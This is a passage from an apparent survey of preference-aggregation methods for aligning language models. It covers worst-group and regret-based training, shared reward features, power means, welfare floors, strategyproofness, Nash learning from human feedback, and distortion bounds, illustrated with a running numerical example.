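Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the "groups" in these methods can also be subjects, such as mathematics and physics, or goals, such as helpfulness and truthfulness. *MINT* (2026) applies the worst-case criterion to goals directly. It ranks candidate responses by how well each meets its weakest objective, then trains on the resulting preferences. When the starting model was badly unbalanced, this raised the reward for the weaker objective from 0.37 to 0.64. If the objectives were the two groups' utilities in the running example, this ranking would put B first, because it compares only single responses, not mixtures.

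### Limiting each group's regret

Maximin requires the developer to say which of two groups is worse off. Comparisons can't show this, because they reveal only the differences between one group's utilities. If the developer adds 1 to the minority's utilities in the running example, making them 1, 1.6 and 2, the predicted choices stay the same. But the majority's utility is now never higher than the minority's, and the maximin policy changes from choosing B most of the time to always choosing A.

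Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, make this objection to MaxMin-RLHF. One remedy is to set each group's lowest score to zero, as the running example does, but they see another problem. Suppose one user values three responses at 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and another values them at 0, 10 and 1. Maximin picks the third response over the second because it gives the worse-off user 0.02 instead of 0.01, even though that user hardly cares and the other user loses 9 points.

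They propose minimising the largest *regret* instead. A group's regret is the expected reward it would get from the policy trained for it alone, minus the expected reward it gets from the policy the developer chooses. Adding a constant to a group's scores doesn't change its regret. In the example of the two users, the largest regret is 0.01 for the second response and 9 for the third, so minimising it selects the second.

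#### Grouping annotators by probability

The method first trains a policy for each group. Like MaxMin-RLHF, it infers the groups by expectation-maximisation, but it gives each annotator a probability of belonging to each group instead of assigning them to one. This probability is proportional to the group's estimated share of annotators multiplied by the chance that a member would make the annotator's choices. The method then trains each group's policy by DPO on everyone's comparisons, weighting each comparison by the probability that its annotator belongs to the group.

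The difference matters for people who have made few choices. If an annotator in the running example has made a single comparison, picking C over A, MaxMin-RLHF would assign them to the minority, since 73% of the minority would choose this way and only 27% of the majority. But the majority is four times as large, so the annotator has a 60% chance of belonging to the majority.

Even the probabilities can't recover groups that the data don't distinguish. If every annotator makes only one comparison, an even split between two responses could come from two opposed groups or from one indifferent group. A revised version of *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026), subtitled *The Necessity of Ternary Preferences*, criticises RLHF and DPO for relying on comparisons between only two responses.

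#### Mixing the groups' policies

Chidambaram and colleagues train a policy for each group, then combine the policies without further training. The system answers each request with one of the policies, picked at random with fixed probabilities. To choose the probabilities, the developer needs to know how much each group would lose under every other group's policy. A policy trained by DPO implies its group's scores, so the developer can estimate these losses from the policies themselves. The losses form a small table, and finding the probabilities that minimise the largest regret amounts to solving a zero-sum game with as many options as there are groups, give or take one.

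With a coefficient of 0.5, the majority gets 0.89 from its own policy and 0.40 from the minority's, a loss of 0.49. The minority gets 0.70 from its own policy and 0.18 from the majority's, a loss of 0.52. Using the majority's policy 49% of the time and the minority's 51% equalises the regrets at 0.25, which gives the majority 0.64 and the minority 0.45. The maximin policy with the same coefficient gave both groups 0.56, so the regret rule favours the majority in this case, because 0.56 is further below what the majority gets from its own policy than what the minority gets from its own.

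The mixture's serious weakness is that it makes the compromise, B, slightly less likely than it was in the reference model. It answers A 44% of the time, B 29% and C 27%. Always answering B would leave regrets of only 0.19 and 0.10, but neither group's policy favours B strongly enough for any mixture of the two to come close to those figures. However, the mixture stays very near the reference model, at a distance of about 0.02 nats, compared with 1.2 for always answering B. Chidambaram and colleagues also describe how to train a new policy to minimise the largest regret, which would let the model move towards the compromise, but their experiment tests only the mixture.

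That experiment was a simulation with three possible responses and no language model. The 200 simulated annotators came from groups with expected shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and each made ten comparisons. The method recovered the sample's actual shares of 53.5%, 33.5% and 13%. Ordinary DPO served the largest group and left the other two with the greatest possible regret, while the mixture gave all three the same regret.

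Each group liked a different response and placed no value on the other two, so there was no compromise response for the mixture to leave out. Equalising regret can also lower overall satisfaction. Always giving the largest group's favourite would satisfy 53.5% of annotators, whereas the nearly equal mixture gives each annotator the response they want only about a third of the time.

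## When worst-group training fails, and the proposed repairs

Worst-group training relies on the reward model of whichever group scores lowest, so an error in that one model can change the policy for everybody. The last section's calculations took the groups' utilities as known, but in practice a developer has to estimate them, sometimes from very little data, and treat one group's points as comparable with another's.

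### Too few comparisons from a small group

The maximin objective ignores group size, but a reward model's accuracy depends on it. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment of Chakraborty and colleagues with smaller and smaller minorities. The minority's average score fell as its share of the data shrank, and came close to the majority's only when the minority supplied about 20% of the comparisons.

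MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model to each group, so everything it learns about a minority comes from the minority's own comparisons. SharedRep-RLHF fits the reward models together, with this score for group u:

score = φ(y) · B w_u

φ(y) is a list of numbers, taken from inside a language model, that describes the prompt and response. The matrix B condenses these numbers into a few shared features, and w_u holds the group's weights on those features, with the weights summing to 1. Everyone's comparisons help to fit B, so only the minority's weights have to be learned from its comparisons alone. For example, if both groups value correct answers, the reward model can learn to recognise them from the majority's data, and the minority's data is needed only to estimate how much correctness matters to the minority.

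When each group has its own reward model, the usual bound on a group's estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons that group made. Mukherjee and colleagues derive a bound for SharedRep-RLHF that shrinks with the square root of the whole dataset's size, which would make it about ten times tighter for a minority with 1% of the data. But this bound can't hold for every group. It implies an almost perfect reward model for a group that made only one of a million comparisons, and one comparison isn't enough to determine the group's weights. The proof wrongly replaces each group's error on its own comparisons with a single group's error on all groups' comparisons.

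The experiments are better evidence. In the film-review test, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority's score gave 70% of the weight to positivity and 30% to brevity. In a second test, on school mathematics problems, the majority's score was weighted 80% on brevity and 20% on correctness, and the minority's was weighted 20% on correctness and 80% on explaining through guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score, and its last row is for a maximin policy trained on the true scores.

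| Minority's share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared features | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| True scores | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

On reviews, shared features helped whatever the minority's share of the data, but on mathematics they helped only up to a 10% share. This is probably because both groups have to use the same 16 features, which helps when the minority has little data but holds it back once it has enough. The mathematics results for separate models are also erratic, since the minority did better with 1% of the data than with 5% or 10%, which a shortage of data can't explain. If a developer can still recruit from the minority, it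 is simpler to collect more comparisons from them.

### Scales that comparisons cannot settle

Worst-group training is also sensitive to the scale of each group's estimated utilities, a problem more data would not solve. Suppose the minority's estimated utilities in the running example were half as large, at 0 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.5 for C. The minority would still rank the responses in the same order, but it would look badly served by almost any policy. Without a KL penalty, the maximin policy's probability of C would rise from 9% to 44%, and the majority's expected utility would fall from 0.64 to 0.39.

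The halving also changes the answer when minimising the largest regret, but in the opposite direction, to 83% B and 17% A. A group with smaller numbers seems to have less to lose, so the regret rule protects it less.

| Rule | Original utilities | Minority's utilities halved |
|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum utility | 91% B, 9% C | 56% B, 44% C |
| Smallest maximum regret | 91% B, 9% C | 83% B, 17% A |
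| Highest minimum gain over the reference model | 74% B, 26% A | 80% B, 20% A |

Comparisons do determine a scale, but it measures how consistently people choose rather than how much they care. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a member of the minority picks C over A 73% of the time with the original utilities and 62% of the time with the halved ones. Each fitted score is a utility divided by the size of the random error in people's choices. Hurried annotators, ambiguous questions and disagreement within a group all shrink the scores, although none of them means that the group has less at stake. If the developer sets each group's lowest score to zero, a group that is merely inconsistent will look poorly served and get extra help.

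The zero point of each group's scores is also arbitrary, as Chidambaram and colleagues objected. In the 2026 version of *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz acknowledge that comparisons leave each group's scores free to shift by a constant, but argue that their linear formula makes the groups comparable anyway. It does so only by convention, because adding the same fixed amounts to the numbers describing every response would shift the groups' scores by different constants without changing any predicted choice.

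Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, adopt a more explicit convention, assuming that every reward has the same known average under some baseline policy. If the baseline is the reference model, maximin training maximises the smallest gain over that model, as in the table's last row. This is easier to defend to stakeholders than an accidental zero point, but it makes no allowance for a group that the reference model already served badly. In the running example, the minority ends up with 0.45 and the majority with 0.78.

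### Neglecting everyone but the worst-served group

Training can go badly if each step uses only the lowest-scoring group's reward, even when the reward models are sound and share a common scale. The policy learns nothing from the other groups' rewards at that step, and if two groups want opposite things, an update for one may undo the last update for the other.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, replace the strict minimum with weights that adapt during training. They designed the method for *federated* training, in which each group keeps its data private and sends the developer only its scores for the model's answers. For each group, the method keeps a running record h of the average reward, made up of 80% of the old value and 20% of the latest one. The group's weight is then proportional to

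e^((1 − h) / 0.1)

A group with a record of 0.7 therefore gets about 2.7 times the weight of a group with a record of 0.8, but the better-served group still counts. The formula for combining the rewards is close to an ordinary weighted average. Once the spread of the groups' rewards falls below about 10% of their mean, the method switches to a plain average.

Srewa and colleagues tested this on survey questions with three small models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. The models had to predict how each population would distribute its answers, or rank the answers by popularity. The rewards came from another model's estimates of the groups' opinions. On the international survey GlobalOpinionQA, the strict minimum often failed to improve results for the worst-served country, which is its purpose. When Gemma-2-2B predicted distributions, that country scored 0.808 under the strict minimum, 0.812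 under plain averaging and 0.843 under APPA. APPA's largest gain over averaging was 28%, when the same model ranked the answers and the worst-country score rose from 0.359 to 0.461.

APPA did not always outperform the strict minimum. On a survey of American demographic groups, the strict minimum gave the worst-served group a slightly better ranking score with two of the three models. With the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the strict minimum also had a higher average score for predicted distributions, 0.823 against APPA's 0.780. The paper's separate fairness index is hard to interpret. For predicted distributions on the international survey, averaging scores between 0.030 and 0.032 below the strict minimum in all nine comparisons, and there is no obvious reason for such a regular gap.

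#### Between the average and the minimum

A developer can also fix the priority for worse-off groups in advance. Xiong and Singh use a family of averages that statisticians call power means. If group g has weight α_g and expected utility u_g, the quantity to maximise is

(sum over groups of α_g × u_g^p)^(1/p), where p is at most 1

The formula gives the ordinary weighted average at p = 1 and the weighted geometric mean at p = 0, and it approaches the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. The table shows the best policies in the running example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and no KL penalty.

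| p | Policy | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 33% A, 67% B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| −1 | 13% A, 87% B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Minus infinity | 91% B, 9% C | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

This family changes the policy gradually as its parameter changes, whereas the compromise that Ramesh and colleagues proposed jumped from one policy to the next. The geometric mean also removes part of the scale problem, because halving the minority's utilities multiplies every policy's total by the same number and leaves the best policy unchanged. The best policy still depends on where zero is set, and the whole family requires non-negative rewards.

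Training directly on such a formula is awkward, because the developer would have to retrain the model after every change to p or the weights. Xiong and Singh break the problem into ordinary weighted averages:

1. Define a target set, which contains every combination of rewards whose power mean reaches a chosen level.
2. Measure the current policy's rewards and find the nearest point in the target set.
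3. Use the direction towards that point as the weights for the next round, and find the best policy for that weighted average.
4. Repeat, averaging over the rounds.

If the developer has already trained one policy for each reward, step 3 needs no further training. The best policy for a weighted average of the rewards is proportional to the product of the separate policies, each raised to the power of its weight. In the running example, combining the majority's and minority's policies with weights of 0.24 and 0.76 gives exactly the maximin policy for a coefficient of 0.5. Unlike the random mixture that Chidambaram and colleagues tested, this product makes the compromise B more likely than it was before training.

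When several groups have different requirements, the target can be the overlap of their target sets, which Xiong and Singh call consensus. They tested the method on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using rewards for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour in place of groups of people. Its minimum reward was better than that of max-min training for harmlessness and helpfulness (0.03 against −0.14) but worse for harmlessness and humour (1.10 against 1.15). In ten tests with two simulated groups, it came closer to the target seven times. Its main advantage is therefore that the developer can easily change the priorities.

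### One group with extreme preferences

Under a strict minimum, any group, however small, can decide the outcome. Suppose the developer adds a third group to the running example that values C at 1 and both A and B at 0. The maximin policy then drops B and answers A and C half the time each. All three groups get 0.5, which is 0.14 less than the original majority and minority each got before. The result would be the same if the developer had mistakenly inferred the third group from mislabelled comparisons.

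Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose maximising average welfare while guaranteeing each person or group a minimum. Writing w for a person's weight, U for their welfare and b for their floor, the developer solves

maximise the sum of w × U, subject to U ≥ b for everyone

They prove that the solution also maximises a weighted sum without floors. In that sum, only people whose floor is *binding*, meaning that they get exactly the minimum, can have extra weight. Worst-group training, by contrast, prioritises the worst-served group however well off it already is.

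Suppose that in the original two-group example each group must get at least what the reference model gave it, 0.71 for the majority and 0.38 for the minority. The best policy without a KL penalty is 37% A and 63% B, which gives the majority 0.81 and the minority 0.38. The minority's floor has the same effect as raising its weight from 0.2 to 0.4. Halving the minority's utilities would also halve its floor, and the policy would not change.

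Floors do not fully solve the problem of the extreme group, however. The reference model gives the third group 0.2. If all three groups must do at least as well as they did before training, only the reference model qualifies, so a single person could veto any change. Lowering the third group's floor to 0.1 lets the majority reach 0.76 while the minority keeps its 0.38. The developer can see how much protecting one group reduces what the others get, but still has to decide how much protection is justified.

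Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how much floors lower average welfare, using the choices of 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset. They described responses by 15 features and assumed that each person's utility is a weighted sum of them. Each person's welfare then depends only on the model's average effect on each feature, so the researchers could calculate the best policies exactly, without training a language model. Maximising average welfare and ordinary RLHF both left some people worse off than if the model had chosen between responses at random. Floors removed these losses but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it further. Most of this reduction came from a few people whose floors were binding, and leaving any one of them out of the data made nearly everyone else better off.

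The researchers also describe the opposite safeguard, which limits how much everyone else may lose when one person is included. It reduces the weight of people whose preferences are hard to accommodate without large losses to others. Applied to the third group, it would restore most of what the others lost, but it would give up on the people that worst-group training is meant to protect.

### Answering strategically

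A group may also seem extreme because its members misreport their preferences. People who know how the developer will combine their answers may be able to get a better result this way.

Under worst-group training, people can gain by appearing worse served than they are. In the running example, the minority could choose more randomly, picking C over A 62% of the time instead of 73% and adjusting their other choices to match. The developer would then infer utilities half their true size and train the model to answer C 44% of the time, raising the minority's true expected utility from 0.64 to 0.78. If only the majority did this, the model would answer A 33% of the time and B 67%, and the majority would get 0.80. But exaggeration can backfire. If the minority pretended that B was worthless, the model would alternate between A and C, and the minority would get only 0.5.

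A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can do better by misreporting. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor a method that maximises average utility is strategyproof. In their example for the average-utility method, one response is worth 0.5 to each of two annotators, and another is worth 0.75 to the first annotator and nothing to the second. The method should choose the first response, which has the higher total. But if the first annotator claims to dislike the feature that the second annotator values, the first response appears worth nothing to the first annotator. The totals become 0.5 and 0.75, the second response wins, and the first annotator gains 0.25. In the worst case, a single strategic annotator can destroy almost all achievable welfare.

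Making a method fully strategyproof can also lower average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k annotators, any such method can deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable average. Their proof adapts a classic voting theorem that says a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Either kind of rule can miss a response that nearly everyone likes.

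#### Taking the median

They therefore settle for a method that is approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each annotator values each feature of a response, takes the median across annotators for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. A median resists manipulation because someone already above it can't raise it by claiming an even higher value, whereas any exaggeration moves an average. What an annotator can gain by misreporting is at most roughly

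constant × κ × √(d / n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each annotator makes, and κ is smaller when those comparisons cover all the policies that training might produce. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the possible gain. If there were 15 features and each annotator made 100 comparisons, for example, the square root would still be about 0.39, so a useful guarantee is likely to need far more comparisons than that.

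The proof also needs the strong assumptions that rewards are linear in known features and that the policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The second assumption fails in the running example, where answering A more often means answering B or C less often. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the method approaches the highest average utility as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow, but this requires the median to approach the average, which it does not do when preferences are lopsided. If 80% of a panel agrees on the value of a feature, the median is the majority's value, however strongly the other 20% feel. The method therefore protects the policy from manipulation partly by ignoring the people whom worst-group training is meant to help.

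#### Choosing a person at random

Under *random dictatorship*, the developer picks one person at random and gives that person's preferred answer. This is fully strategyproof under the assumptions of Wojtowicz and colleagues, because a person's report matters only if they are picked, so nobody has a reason to lie. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that the developer doesn't need a separate model for each person. A single model that varies its answers can give each person the same expected welfare as separate models would, exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

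In the running example, this policy answers A 80% of the time and C 20% of the time. It never gives the compromise, and it leaves the minority with 0.2, down from 0.38 before training. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that average welfare can fall arbitrarily far short of the best possible. The worst cases arise when a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else slightly prefers the opposite. The loss was limited in the four datasets they studied, which also covered kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems.

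They also show that ordinary RLHF has the same effect as answering each request by picking a random annotator and following that annotator's choice, if the training questions match those the model will face. RLHF is therefore strategyproof if annotators always choose the response they like better. This is compatible with the finding of Siththaranjan and colleagues that pooling rewards misreporting, because Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two responses at a time, where voting for the one you dislike can only hurt you. With three or more responses to rank, annotators can still gain by pretending to dislike their favourite's closest competitor.

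## Training against the strongest rival response

To use worst-group training, a developer has to identify groups and put their utilities on a common scale. Nash training avoids both problems by using only the answers to comparisons. The developer looks for the policy π that maximises

the lowest value, over all rival policies π′, of P(π beats π′)

P(π beats π′) is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. A rival can always copy π and win half the time, so no policy can guarantee more than 50%. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that some policy guarantees at least 50% against every rival. If two players compete by choosing policies and both choose this one, neither gains by switching, so their choices form a *Nash equilibrium*.

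### A cycle in which every response loses

Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses in the orders X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y, and everyone follows their own ranking. Two thirds of people prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's preferences are consistent. A policy that always gives the same response therefore loses two thirds of its comparisons against one of the other two.

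If a policy gives the three responses with probabilities x, y and z, it wins these shares of comparisons against a rival that always gives one response:

- against X: 1/2 + (z − y)/6
- against Y: 1/2 + (x − z)/6
- against Z: 1/2 + (y − x)/6

These are all at least one half only if z ≥ y, x ≥ z and y ≥ x, which means all three probabilities must equal one third. Rivals that mix responses do no better, because their results are averages of the three results above.

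Pooled training would give X, Y and Z equal scores. But if the first group grew to 34% and the others shrank to 33%, X would score slightly higher than the rest, and with a low enough KL coefficient the model would answer X almost every time. With Nash training, it would answer X 34% of the time, Y 32% and Z 34%. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar cycle to argue that the Nash policy reflects diverse preferences better and does not change abruptly when the population changes slightly. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) mentions another advantage, which is that merging data from two populations with the same minimax winner does not change the winner.

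### Why this minimax does not protect a minority

The running example has no cycle. Across all stakeholders, A beats B 53% of the time and C 64% of the time. Without a KL penalty, Nash training therefore produces a policy that always answers A, which gives the majority 1 and the minority 0. The maximin policy gave both groups about 0.64.

Worst-group training takes the minimum over groups of people, while Nash training takes it over rival responses and averages each comparison over everyone. Under Nash training, a minority that loses every vote therefore has no more influence than its share of the votes.

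A KL penalty softens the result without changing whom it favours. Munos and colleagues subtract τ × KL divergence for each player, and the equilibrium then has a familiar form:

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(P(y beats π)/τ)

The policy appears on both sides, so the developer has to find it by repeated adjustment. With τ = 0.1, the equilibrium policy in the running example answers A 65% of the time, B 29% and C 6%. The majority gets 0.85 and the minority 0.24, about the same as under pooled training with a coefficient of 0.5 (0.83 and 0.26). The two coefficients are on different scales, because τ is measured in win probability and the pooled coefficient in score.

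### A model of preferences between pairs

For Nash training, Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes two responses to a prompt and predicts the chance that a random person prefers the first. They suggest starting with a language model prompted to pick the better of two responses, then training it on human comparisons. Unlike a reward model, which gives each response a single score, a preference model can represent preferences that form a cycle.

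It also removes a weakness of pooled scores, which depend on how often each pair appears in the data. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the prediction for a pair is the share of people who prefer the first response, regardless of which other pairs the panel compared. With limited data, estimates for rarely compared pairs are still poor.

A preference model is more flexible than a reward model, but it requires the developer to generate more text for every prompt. A reward model can score one response on its own, while a preference model has to compare each response with at least one other.

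### Finding the policy by self-play

The obvious way to solve a two-player game is to train two models against each other, but this takes more memory and is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that one model is enough. The game is symmetric, so two players who start from the same policy and follow the same rule would always make the same update. The developer can therefore sample several responses from a single policy and reward each one according to how often it beats the others. For a language model with one response per prompt, the idealised update is

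π_next(y) is proportional to π_now(y) × e^(η × P(y beats π_now))

where η is the step size. If one response clearly beats all the others, this procedure finds it quickly. The guarantee, however, applies to the average of all the policies produced during training, not to the last one.

In the cycle, suppose the policy answers X half the time and Y and Z a quarter of the time each. Z wins 54% of its comparisons with this policy, X wins 50% and Y wins 46%, so Z becomes more common. Y then gains because it beats Z, and X gains after that because it beats Y. The policy keeps circling the equilibrium, and only its average over time approaches one third for each answer. To use the average, a developer would have to store many copies of a large model and pick one for each response.

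Munos and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called Nash-MD. At each step, the policy competes against a blend of itself and the reference model, made by multiplying powers of their probabilities, which pulls it back from the circle. In the idealised case, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the last policy after T steps is at most

8 / (τ² × (T + 1))

The equilibrium here is for the game with the KL penalty. A weaker penalty brings it closer to the original minimax winner, but dividing the penalty's weight τ by ten makes the bound a hundred times larger.

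Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, update the reference model instead. They solve the penalised game, make its solution the new reference model, and repeat. They prove that each solution is closer to an equilibrium of the original game than the previous one, until the sequence reaches an equilibrium. In practice, they replace the reference model after a fixed number of steps, since it is hard to tell when training has reached an equilibrium. On safety prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, their 2-billion-parameter model beat its starting point 52% of the time after one round and 80% after three. A version trained without self-play won 30% of the time and tied 54%.

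Moving the reference model can let errors in the preference model grow larger, because the original reference model no longer limits how far the policy moves. The convergence theorem does not account for this drawback.

### What the experiments found

Munos and colleagues tested several opponents on a summarisation task, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as judge. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won against the reference model and against a model trained by ordinary RLHF.

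| Opponent during training | Against the reference model | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 98.3 | 48.9 |
| Blend, 12.5% weight on the reference model | 98.2 | 59.8 |
| Blend, 50% weight | 98.5 | 50.1 |
| Blend, 75% weight | 96.5 | 28.4 |
| The reference model only | 94.3 | 14.8 |

Training only against the reference model produced a policy that easily beat that model but lost badly to RLHF, so the choice of opponent clearly matters. The 59.8% figure is weaker evidence that Nash training is better than RLHF, because it is the best result from six blends and the researchers warn that the two methods used separately trained models of human preference, which may have differed in quality.

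Swamy and colleagues tested the cycle directly, with three simulated populations and three options. Across a range of population sizes, self-play found the minimax winner almost exactly, while a reward model usually led to a single option. Their other experiments used simulated robots. When they randomly reversed some preference labels, self-play did noticeably worse than a reward model on some tasks, because the reward model averaged out the noise.

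#### SPPO

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, adapted the self-play update to language models. Their method, SPPO, samples five responses to each prompt, estimates each one's win rate from comparisons among the five, and trains on the best and the worst. The loss for a response y is

loss = (ln(π(y) / π_now(y)) − η × (win rate of y − 1/2))²

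SPPO gives each response its own target, based on its win rate. A response that wins half its comparisons keeps its probability. With a step size of 1, a response that wins 60% should become about 10% more likely, because e^0.1 ≈ 1.105. DPO trains only on the gap between two responses, so it can widen that gap while making both less likely. SPPO's experiments follow its theory only loosely. The convergence theorem requires a small step size when there are many rounds, but the experiments used 1,000, at which a response that wins 60% should become e^100 times as likely.

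Wu and colleagues used SPPO to train Mistral-7B, a small open model, for three rounds, with a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model called PairRM. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against its own. Mistral's win rate, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, rose from 17.1% to 24.8% after the first round, 26.9% after the second and 28.5% after the third. Repeated DPO reached 24.2% in the second round and fell to 22.3% in the third. SPPO also raised Llama-3-8B's win rate from 22.9% to 38.8%.

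More rounds of training did not keep raising the win rate. In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) ran SPPO on Mistral for nine rounds, and the win rate peaked at 29.2% in the third. They attribute the later decline to over-optimisation against PairRM. Adding a penalty for distance from the reference model raised the third-round win rate to 35.4%. The penalty also made the responses more varied, which matters for Nash training because its solution is sometimes a mixture of responses.

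Wang and colleagues criticise penalised games for failing to capture true human preferences. But Tang and colleagues' results suggest that keeping the penalty works better when the preference model is small and imperfect. Neither experiment tested how Nash training treats people who disagree, since each used one preference model for everyone and measured success mainly with automated judges.

### How comparisons hide the strength of preferences

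Even a perfect preference model predicts only how often people prefer one response to another, not how strongly. Suppose that 60% of people value response P at 0.6 and response Q at 0.5, while the other 40% value P at 0 and Q at 1. A majority prefers P, but the average utility is 0.36 for P and 0.70 for Q.

Which response wins depends on how reliably people choose the one they like better. Let the chance of choosing P over Q be σ(s × (utility of P − utility of Q)), where s is the *choice scale*. The running example used s = 1.

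| Choice scale | The 60% choose P | The 40% choose P | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 1% | 38% |
| 20 | 88% | 0% | 53% |

At a scale of 5, the 60% who slightly prefer P still often choose Q, while the 40% who strongly prefer Q almost always choose it, so Q wins. At a scale of 20, even a slight preference decides most choices, so P wins despite having about half Q's average utility. The winner changes at a scale of about 16. With only two responses, pooled and Nash training make the same mistake, and asking more people would not correct it.

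*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures such losses by the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a training method delivers. In the example, at a scale of 20, this ratio is 0.70/0.36, or about 1.9. A method's *distortion* is the largest such ratio over all possible populations. The paper assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities.

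Distortion depends only on average utility. In the running example, always answering A gives the highest possible average utility, 0.80, so the ratio is 1, the best possible value, even though the minority gets nothing.

### The guarantee for Nash training

The logistic curve is steepest for small differences in utility and flattens for large ones. Gölz and colleagues therefore enclose it between straight lines. If u and v are a person's utilities for two responses, the chance of choosing the first satisfies

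chance − 1/2 ≤ s × (u/4 − ℓ × v), where ℓ = (σ(s) − 1/2) / s

The coefficient 1/4 comes from the curve's slope at zero, and ℓ from the line joining its values at differences of 0 and 1. The inequality is linear in the utilities, so it also holds for averages over people and responses. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with any rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. Its average chance minus 1/2 is therefore at least zero, which gives

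0 ≤ (Nash policy's average utility)/4 − ℓ × (best average utility)

Rearranging, the best average utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) times what Nash training delivers, and

1/(4ℓ) = (s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

This is roughly s/2 when the scale is large. The same proof works when both policies must stay within a KL limit. The proof assumes unlimited data, but the guarantee does not depend on how the developer sampled the pairs.

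If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee more. For example, suppose the scale is 20 and 1% of people value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 99% value the special response at 0 and each of many alternatives at about 0.001. Every comparison then splits evenly, so the data can't identify the special response, even though its average utility is ten times that of any other. With several comparisons per person, a method could look for patterns in each person's choices, but pooled and Nash training both ignore them.

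### Why pooled training can do much worse

Without a KL limit, pooled training's distortion is at least about s when the scale is large, and at most the square of the Nash bound.

| Choice scale | Nash training, bound | Pooled training without a KL limit, upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 |

Gölz and colleagues show that, with a KL limit, pooled training's distortion can grow exponentially with the scale. The distortion has no upper limit if the developer can choose arbitrarily which pairs to compare. Their construction relies on comparing responses that the reference model hardly ever gives.

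In one example, the choice scale is 10 and the three possible responses are called Popular, Mild and Niche. Nearly everyone values Popular at 1, Mild at 0.1 and Niche at 0. The remaining three people in every 10,000 value Niche at 1 and the other two responses at 0. Almost every comparison in the data involves Popular, which nearly always wins. Mild beats Popular in about 2.7 of every 10,000 comparisons, while Niche beats it in about 3.5 because its few supporters choose it reliably. The reward model therefore scores Niche above Mild.

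If the reference model almost never gives Popular and splits its other answers evenly between Mild and Niche, a KL limit of ln 2 is too small to make Popular common, but it allows the policy to answer Niche nearly every time. Mild would have given more than 300 times the average utility of Niche. Nash training would avoid this mistake because it uses the direct comparison between Mild and Niche, which Mild wins 73% of the time.

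### The reply: train on what the model actually says

Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the compared responses come from the reference model itself. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, ICML 2026) answers this question for a version of RLHF that clips rewards, which limits extreme scores. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to s × B, where B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between how often a response appears in the comparisons and how often the reference model gives it. When the two frequencies match for every response, distortion grows only in proportion to s, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor.

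The two papers are compatible because the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the comparisons and the reference model, not from pooling alone. A developer who samples pairs from the reference model, as is usual, is in the favourable case, but one who reuses public comparisons of another model's responses may not be.

The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* goes further, describing a matched model as nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. A guarantee proportional to the choice scale does not imply that, because at a scale of 20 even the optimal bound allows a method to deliver only a tenth of the best average utility. The result is a good reason to match the data to the model before replacing RLHF with Nash training, but it does not protect a minority.

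### Answering in proportion to support

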